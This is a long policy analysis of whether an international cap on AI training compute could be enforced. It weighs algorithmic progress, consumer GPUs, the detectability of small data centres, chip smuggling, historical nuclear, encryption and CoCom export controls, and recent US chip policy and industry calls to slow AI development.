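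About half of the algorithmic advances took no more computation to develop than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which took roughly 10^21 FLOP. About half could also have been developed on no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

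Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress much. MIRI's draft treaty allows any run below 10^22 FLOP (about ten times what GPT-2 took) without permission, and undeclared clusters up to twice his eight-chip limit. So its compute limits alone would have allowed at least half of the innovations in his list.

Barnett's figures omit failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that an idea succeeds at scale, so the inventors probably used more compute than he counted. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the total compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap near that level might then slow progress. However, researchers may use more compute because they have more,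 so the trend does not prove that they need it.

The findings of Gundlach and Barnett can both be true, because a method that works best at large scale may take little compute to invent. The transformer is the best example. Barnett estimates that its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about 42 minutes at the speed the draft treaty assumes. Under a cap, someone could still invent the next transformer but might not realise how good it was. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale. A violator who tried such ideas in a secret large run would risk choosing ones that failed, but could gain years of progress at once by choosing one that worked.

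### Fewer researchers, or automated ones

A cap might also shrink the AI industry and leave fewer people working on efficiency. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency depends on all the research done so far, and each further improvement is harder to find. Staff at leading AI companies has recently grown about 2.3-fold a year, so past rates of progress reflect a rapidly growing workforce as well as a steady supply of ideas.

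The effect could be large. With staff growing that fast, all past research adds up to only about 1.2 years of work at the current level. If efficiency rose 6x a year over the same period, the simplest version of this model has efficiency growing as total research to the power of 2.1. A 625-fold gain would then require total research to grow 22-fold. That would take about 24 years with a workforce frozen at its current size, compared with 3.6 years if past growth continued. If efficiency had instead risen 16x a year, the same gain would take about seven years with a frozen workforce, compared with 2.3. The exact numbers are unreliable because the simplest version ignores duplicated work and assumes that historical staff growth caused all the gains. Still, extending past rates into a world with a cap could be badly wrong.

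AI systems doing the research could have the opposite effect. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress became self-sustaining and kept accelerating in 49 per cent of cases, even with no growth in chips or human staff. He warns against reading that figure as the probability that this will happen. His model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would slow progress, which is the aim of a cap. Still, MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, so a cap on training would not by itself stop them from using those models to look for better algorithms.

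### Gaming cards

If the compute requirement fell far enough, a violator could use consumer chips. People buy graphics cards mainly to play video games, but the cards do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank IAPS written before August 2025, estimated that the best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips. They offered three to six times as much theoretical computing power per dollar.

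Gaming cards are less useful for training than these figures suggest. IAPS expected data-centre chips to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. Gaming cards also have less memory, and Nvidia's software licence forbids using many of them in data centres. But IAPS thought a determined group of engineers could manage most of the practical problems, and Chinese workshops were reportedly already fitting gaming cards with more memory for AI work.

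IAPS estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort to get around American export controls could collect hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, or even millions, over ten years. That would be enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the leading companies. But someone trying to break a falling compute cap would only need to complete one forbidden training run.

If three gaming cards match one H100 data-centre chip, 48 cards would match the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. The cards would cost less than $150,000, compared with about $500,000 for 16 H100s at roughly $31,000 each. Inspectors can follow AI chips from a few factories to a fairly small number of buyers, but they would have much more trouble tracing gaming cards in millions of homes.

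*The Closing Window* suggests that governing compute would probably become infeasible if a single gaming card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Since three cards equal one H100, the run in the earlier example would need 30,000 times less compute. At a steady rate, that reduction would take 9.4 years at 3x a year, 5.8 at 6x, 3.7 at 16x and 2.5 at 60x. Training on a single card is less plausible than training on the 16 H100s. The best gaming cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of at most about two billion parameters by conventional methods. Nobody has shown that such a small model could have the capabilities of one trained on 10,000 chips. A gaming card can run somewhat larger models, but training takes several times as much memory per parameter.

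### Restricting research

The obvious way to keep the compute requirement from falling is to restrict the research that lowers it. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some AI research as well as training. Barnett, also at MIRI, argues that compute caps probably need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks, to hold back algorithmic progress. He accepts that this would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks.

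In both precedents, attempts to keep know-how secret failed. The Nth Country team designed a bomb from open literature, and American academics invented public-key cryptography independently of GCHQ, which already had it.

AI companies already keep many of their methods secret from each other, but open models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months. Competitors have kept up partly by hiring each other's staff, reading published research and learning from each other's products. Companies guard secrets less tightly than governments do, but this record suggests that hiding a method would delay its spread by months rather than decades.

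One leak or one independent discovery can defeat secrecy, because the knowledge it protects already exists. A ban on research would aim to prevent the discovery itself. Most scientists want to publish, be paid and work with colleagues, and a law that made certain work illegal everywhere would take away most of those rewards. Neither precedent tested such a ban. The United States restricted what its scientists could disclose or export, but it kept paying for research on better weapons and ciphers.

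Such a ban would be hard to define and enforce. Companies want to cut the cost of running permitted models, and some of the engineering that does this also makes training cheaper. Many experiments fit on hardware that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, and some need hardly any computation. Inspectors would therefore have to watch researchers as well as chips, perhaps through interviews and whistleblower protections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect both methods to be useful for checking many kinds of commitment. They would probably work best against large teams, because more people would know about the work, and worst against someone working alone.

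A ban that only partly succeeded would still be valuable, in proportion to how much it slowed research. If it cut progress from 6x a year to about 2.4x, researchers would take two years to make the gains they now make in one. The time until 16 chips could replace 10,000 would double, from 3.6 years to 7.2.

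## How small a hidden computing site can be before inspectors miss it

The nuclear comparison suggests that governments could enforce a compute cap, but the encryption comparison suggests otherwise. A third possibility is that enforcement would work only until a small site is enough for a forbidden training run.

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten argue for this view in *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. For each measure, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the facility size or FLOP level below which it stops working. They conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners were not trying to hide them, but that smaller sites would be much harder to find.

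### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control every group of chips large enough to break the agreement. Inspectors therefore have to keep registered chips within the rules, track new chips from the factory, and find existing undeclared chips.

Registered chips are the easiest to deal with because inspectors know where they are. Cameras, sensors and reruns of declared jobs can cover every chip whatever the level of the cap, and inspectors can have the whole site switched off if doubts remain. A lower cap brings in more sites and makes enforcement more expensive. It may also make these methods less reliable at large sites that stay on, because a forbidden run takes up a smaller share of the site's work. A site with 10,000 H100s would need only 17 minutes to perform 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could still shut the site down, but owners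 who lose the use of their chips also lose much of their reason to cooperate.

Tracking new chips depends on the supply chain being narrow. If the cap were lower, thieves could break it by stealing fewer chips in transit, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular size at which tracking stops working. Secret chip factories would become more practical if violators could use fewer or simpler chips, but a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

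Inspectors have to search for undeclared chips without knowing whether any exist. If they track new chips successfully, they need to do this search only once, when the agreement starts, because the hidden stock can then only shrink as chips fail. Better algorithms would still make each surviving chip more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared paid less attention to this search than to monitoring registered chips.

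### What a site looks like from outside

Satellite analysts recognise large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in high-resolution images to estimate how much power a site's computers use. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but draw about 10 megawatts continuously, nearly all of which becomes heat. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out.

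| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 117 days |

The last column uses the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A site with 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container and could exceed that limit in about four months.

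The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 3 per cent of them, or nearly 180,000, have central chillers like those a 1,000-chip site might use. Visiting each for a day would take about thirteen times as many inspection days as the IAEA spends in the field each year. With good records, inspectors could rule out most of them without a visit.

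Electricity use gives a second clue, because data centres keep drawing power at night, when most businesses use much less. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. Even the upper figure is close to the number of nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. But the same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of American businesses use similar amounts of power. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Foreign inspectors can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they would need electricity companies' cooperation to get data on power use.

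The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer. His automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or the tools of an intelligence agency, might reveal smaller sites.

Finding a data centre somewhere in the world is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. Epoch warns that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The 100-megawatt threshold is ten times the size at which satellites are supposed to be reliable. Epoch concentrates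 on the largest sites and uses only public sources, so a government could do better, but probably not by satellite alone. Satellite images are also unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors would have to go inside to find out.

### From chips to FLOP

A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If satellites miss sites smaller than this, they protect well only against violations that need more computation than that.

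Such a site would need more than three years to exceed the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, but only 12 days to exceed another proposal's cap of 10^25 FLOP and little more than a day to exceed MIRI's cap. Satellites might therefore be enough to enforce the highest cap at first, but the lower caps would require other kinds of evidence from the start. The highest cap would soon lose this advantage, because regulators would have to lower it below 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP after a little over two years if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, or after about eleven months if it fell sixteenfold a year.

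Deliberate concealment makes all these figures less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards. If violators could train on those, inspectors would miss some sites even after finding every specialised AI chip.

### Following the purchases

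Inspectors might find the chips' owner more easily than the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The total appears to be in H100-equivalents. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

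"Traced" here means only that Epoch AI has estimated who owns the chips, using company accounts, analysts' research and press reports. Epoch does not try to establish which country the chips are in, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it had identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the total. However, many of the untraced chips belong to smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and national AI projects that have no reason to hide, and governments could demand the sales records that Epoch lacks.

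Five companies held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This growing concentration should make the search easier. But Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China together could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The rest would be about 300,000 chips, enough for 30 sites of 10,000 or 3,000 sites of 100. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group describes "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling of covert projects.

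Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace through sales records because the recorded buyer no longer has them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined evidence of chips leaving legal channels with evidence about dealers inside China. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged schemes account for about 90% of that total, which suggests either that a few large operations dominate the trade or that small ones are rarely exposed.

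Epoch guesses that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the diverted chips, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It also notes that catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments. Under a treaty, inspectors would not need to stop a delivery if they could find the chips afterwards. Reselling these chips is legal in China and many dealers advertise them, so a Chinese government that had accepted a cap could probably trace a good part of the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten leave for later work the question of whether it could convince the United States that it had found enough.

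Paper records can also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite images of two large AI sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found inconsistencies at both. Inspectors would do better to check records against images than to rely on either alone.

### How governments found secret enrichment plants

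Centrifuge plants are also hard to recognise from outside, and governments have found them largely through human sources and by tracking purchases. An Iranian opposition group publicly named the site at Natanz in 2002, before the plant there was finished. Western intelligence agencies watched a second Iranian site, Fordow, for some time before their governments announced it in 2009. Governments discovered Libya's programme through Khan's shipments.

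Physical evidence has been more useful for reactors, which are large and hot. Thermal satellite images helped analysts conclude that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again, according to Stanford HAI, a university research institute. But the analysts already knew where the reactor was. North Korea finished an enrichment plant without any public sign of it, and Iraq hid a large programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War.

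This record gives some hope that limits can be enforced at sites too small for satellites to recognise, but it also shows that discovery can take years. A year's delay might be acceptable if a state still had to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. But a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break the draft treaty's ban in 12 days, and the chips would keep no trace of the violation.

For now, large computing sites are easier to find than centrifuge plants. The small centrifuge plant that Kemp describes needs only a diesel generator, which supplies far less power than 10,000 H100s use. Inspectors would probably lose this advantage once a few hundred chips were enough for the restricted computing, and the sites could keep shrinking after that.

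Encryption never needed a site large enough for inspectors to detect. PGP ran on computers people had bought for other purposes, with no extra staff and no noticeable change in electricity use. An eavesdropper could often recognise an encrypted message, but an inspector could not tell in advance which of millions of homes and offices would send one.

### Informants and training over many sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no access to the suspected state, such as satellites and spies, from those that need its approval, such as inspections. A government therefore usually needs intelligence before it can ask to see a particular building.

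In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence might each be able to verify compliance alone, with satellite images as a supplement. These three checks need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are.

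Informants are less likely to expose a small site because fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. If ten people know, it is less than 10 per cent. The real chances are unknown and would vary greatly between countries. Baker and colleagues studied only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their work gives little support for relying on informants to find a site with 100 chips.

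A violator might instead spread one training run over many small sites, each below the size that owners have to register. The original draft treaty forbade this but did not make it easy enough to detect, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI now proposes that owners also register any site with more memory than 16 H100s have. It estimates that a large secret run would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

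Spreading a run across more sites makes each one harder to recognise, but it also involves more people. MIRI expects a large operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each, and considers it highly unlikely that all of them would stay secret. In the calculation above, if each of 1,000 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the operation, a report would be almost certain. Exposure becomes less likely as algorithms improve, because a run that needs fewer chips also needs fewer sites and technicians.

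Barnett considers further responses, such as lowering the registration limit, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the search to intelligence agencies. He warns that a lower limit would be more intrusive and that skilled violators might defeat traffic monitoring. AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on training across distant sites, and he thinks this knowledge would be hard to contain once it was good enough.

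### Changes that governments could not undo

Barnett grades fifteen developments by how hard they would be to reverse. He classes a state's refusal of inspectors as reversible, because the state can change its mind, and the defeat of monitoring equipment as reversible too. Chips that have spread widely would be difficult to recover, and better algorithms and dangerous models would be almost impossible to take back.

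Many of these developments make others worse. A hidden stock of chips that is too small for a forbidden training run today may be large enough after another year of algorithmic progress. If somebody then trains a dangerous model, inspectors have to stop people from running it as well as from training another. The smallest site that matters would drop at once from thousands of chips to the few needed to run one copy. The developer could offer to delete the model, but ordinary training saves many copies on different chips, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that none remain.

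Barnett's larger worry is that governments would not notice when they had lost control. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore wants governments to act before deciding whether to restrict AI at all, by locating existing stockpiles, requiring new chips to report their location, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. These steps would keep more of the world's chips in places large enough for inspectors to find.

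The case for these steps holds whether the breaking point is 10,000 chips or 1,000, which is useful because there is so little evidence for either number. The case is less helpful for deciding how urgent the steps are, because Barnett doesn't estimate how much harder a cap would become to enforce with each year of delay. A government that thinks dangerous AI is unlikely could accept every step and still choose to wait.

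## Whether governments would keep paying for the control

A compute cap would last only as long as governments thought it worth the cost. Nuclear controls cost the states that ran them fairly little, and the cost did not grow much over time. Encryption controls became more costly as internet commerce grew, until the US government gave most of them up.

### The nuclear bargain

States with nuclear weapons had an obvious reason to stop others from getting them. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in almost everything else, but they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both attended the first meetings of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975.

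In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology with other states under international supervision, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made this a formal commitment. Under Article IV, members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise each other "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information.

The help was less generous than it sounded. Only about thirty countries run power reactors, and the main exporters agreed among themselves to withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants. Many developing countries resented this, but nearly all of them stayed in the treaty, probably mostly because, as Jenkins says, it spared them an arms race with their neighbours.

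Few companies lost much business to nuclear export controls. Reactor makers could still sell reactors and fuel, which made up most of the trade. The main exception was a 1975 deal in which West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. West Germany refused US pressure to cancel the deal, although in 1977 it stopped offering reprocessing technology to new customers. Brazil has finished only one of the eight reactors. Reactor orders fell sharply around the world from the late 1970s, so exporters lost less and less business by being strict.

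Unlike nuclear controls, encryption controls gave foreign customers a weaker product and nothing in return. American companies also lost sales in a market that was growing every year.

### CoCom

Governments have also tried to control computers, which are physical goods like centrifuges but sell in a huge commercial market. The longest attempt was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1949 to 1994, this group of Western governments kept lists of goods that members should not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. CoCom had no founding treaty and grew to 17 members, which were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia.

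In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on chip sales to China. One is that lists of restricted goods tend to grow. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pushed its allies to restrict even personal computers sold in ordinary shops.

Controlled goods also get through. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents had the job of stealing foreign technology. CoCom's members asked for thousands of exceptions to their own rules each year in the 1970s. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade.

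Third, controls set allies against each other. In the early 1980s, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline, and European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions. Cheating also spread among allies. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. The Soviet navy used Toshiba's machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

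Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* is more favourable, concluding that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked. They base this mainly on the fact that Soviet computing stayed well behind for the whole period. But they also describe poor enforcement. The United States was the only member that controlled what happened to goods after their first sale. Soviet archives show state bodies competing for the same Western machines. A truck factory, a weapons plant and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be trying to get one IBM computer. Soviet planners therefore wasted much of what their spies obtained, which makes it harder to credit CoCom with the lag.

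The two accounts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lind and Mastanduno accept that CoCom may have helped, and cite a US official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics contributed to a lead of about two to five years. Whether that lead counts as a success depends on what the delay was meant to achieve.

CoCom is an encouraging precedent, because its members kept it going for 45 years despite constant complaints. But the Soviet Union threatened all of them, and trade with its bloc never exceeded 10 per cent of their total trade. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect allies to tire of chip controls sooner, and they advise Washington to keep the list of controlled goods short. A falling compute cap would make that advice hard to follow, since regulators would have to add weaker and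 weaker hardware to the list. CoCom, however, existed only to deny goods to rivals. If China joined a cap, its trading partners would not have to choose between the cap and the Chinese market.

### Limits on fast computers

The United States went on limiting exports of fast computers after CoCom ended. From 1991 regulators expressed a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they worked out from its specifications. In simplified form, they multiplied the number of operations a processor could do each second by

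1/3 + W/96

where W is the number of bits it handled at once. A 64-bit processor therefore got full credit and a 32-bit processor two-thirds. Each additional processor sharing the same memory counted for 75 per cent. A machine with eight 64-bit processors, each performing a billion operations a second, would score 1,000 × (1 + 7 × 0.75) = 6,250 MTOPS.

In October 1995 the Clinton administration divided countries into four groups for computer exports. Close allies could buy any computer, and a few embargoed states could buy almost none. For a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers and above 7,000 to civilian ones, though the civilian limit soon changed.

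| Announced | Civilian limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. Most of the increase came after mid-1999.

Officials had held the limit steady until then partly because of a scandal. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and an IBM machine reached another Russian laboratory. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS to this group of countries. It also made the president wait 180 days before raising that level.

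Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to fall under the rules. In 1999 the rules covered Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, and Apple ran a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding it. The government could license a few hundred supercomputers a year but could not review every desktop sale. Clinton promised to reconsider the limits every six months, and in 2000 Congress cut the waiting period for raising them to 60 days.

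Buyers could also link ordinary machines. In 1994 engineers working for NASA connected 16 personal computers into a system called Beowulf, and laboratories around the world copied the idea. The export rules applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could import a hundred small computers without a licence and link them. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective for this reason and that MTOPS was an outdated measure.

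A compute cap would avoid the second problem in principle, because it counts all the operations in a training run no matter how many machines share the work. The first problem would be worse. US officials kept their limit unchanged for less than four years while the market grew. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, regulators would have to cut a cap by a factor of more than 70,000 in the six years it took the computer limit to rise 27-fold.

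Two differences make the comparison less discouraging. Data-centre AI chips are still a separate product with fairly few large buyers, whereas by 1999 the restricted computers were on sale in shops. The government also raised the old limits partly so that American companies could keep selling abroad, but a cap on training would still allow companies to sell computers for other work.

### American chip policy in 2025 and 2026

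Recent US policy on AI chips has changed direction several times. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Companies could have sold freely to the United States' 18 closest partners. Most other countries would each have had a quota equal to about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, with some exemptions for approved companies and small orders.

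Nvidia and several foreign governments objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It had no replacement ready. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies in China, which could not lawfully buy the best chips, appeared to be free to rent them in data centres in Malaysia and other nearby countries.

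The administration also changed its mind about the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules on sales to China. It restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and had allowed them again by August, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno comment that such trades undermine the security purpose of export controls. This kind of bargaining would damage a cap even more, because the parties would have to believe that nobody would trade the limits away.

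In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of the seller's shipments to American customers, independent US laboratories had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on chips passing through the United States. The tariff gave the US Treasury a direct financial interest in continued sales.

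Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but shipments were much smaller than the policy allowed, mainly because the Chinese government restricted imports. It wants its companies to use domestic chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Those 600,000 are nearly as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

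Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $19 billion at roughly $31,000 each, so Nvidia either had not counted most of them as sales that quarter or held fewer there than reported. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China but did not explain why.

The day before, the Commerce Department had released a rule against renting out chips to get around the controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 750 H100s could exceed the treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit in about 16 days, so even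 this strict rule would permit training that the draft would ban.

The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that total revenue would not suffer because other customers wanted more chips than the company could make, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported. If she is right, refusing to sell to one country costs Nvidia little revenue while chips are scarce. A global cap on training would reduce demand everywhere, so Nvidia could not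 make up the loss by finding other buyers.

### Calls to slow down

Some of the companies that would have to obey a limit have asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops Grok, responded favourably. Some staff want much more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

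None of the company leaders is asking for a strict compute cap. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei's November essay offers two ways a law could slow the most powerful models. It could limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, or forbid them to train or use models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the capability-based rule.

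Acting alone, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next large model from November to January and promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making AI more capable. The law Amodei proposes would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much longer a company will wait when its rivals have to wait too, though Amodei says Anthropic may extend its 14-day wait.

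Outsiders disagree about how much Anthropic gives up by taking these steps. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it does so only sometimes. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to do much harm, but one morning's trading shows little about how they would react to a permanent limit.

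The US government has refused to slow development. In *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Trump told reporters two days after Amodei's September essay that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and his allies dismiss the companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving.

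Trump repeated his position in China on 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he opposed any global regulation that might hold the technology back, while Xi Jinping asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi did not offer to limit training either, but the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the countries. The agreement was probably easier to reach for that reason, because neither side had to give up a more capable system.

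At home, the US administration has relied on the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. On 3 December, it agreed with them that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures cost the companies little and do not limit the size of training runs.

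### Does commercial value doom a strict cap?

The nuclear treaty banned the spread of bombs, which almost nobody wanted to buy, and left the profitable reactor business legal, so companies lost no money. A compute cap would forbid companies to make better versions of what they sell. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for a slower pace. Companies that expect a market anywhere near that size will lobby hard against a strict limit, and governments that expect taxes and growth from AI will be inclined to listen.

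Governments would also give up more each year by keeping the control. If regulators held AI at a fixed level of capability, better methods would make it cheaper each year to build more capable systems, and the gap between what companies could sell and what the law allowed would widen. Encryption controls collapsed because of this kind of growing loss. The IAEA could keep its significant quantities unchanged for decades partly because no growing industry was pressing to change them.

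Still, a cap might benefit some of the most valuable companies. A limit on new training would protect the companies with the best existing models from newcomers, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the five recognised nuclear powers. Critics already accuse Anthropic of wanting rules for this reason. Companies could also keep selling access to their existing models, and Nvidia could keep selling chips to run them. But a leading company might stop wanting a cap if its investors had paid for growth that only better models could deliver.

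Governments have also shown that they will give up large sales for security. In 2026 the United States restricted access to chips that Chinese companies wanted to rent, and China kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that its own companies were short of. By the Jefferies estimate, one American rule put at risk at least two hundred times as much money as the IAEA spent on nuclear safeguards in 2014.

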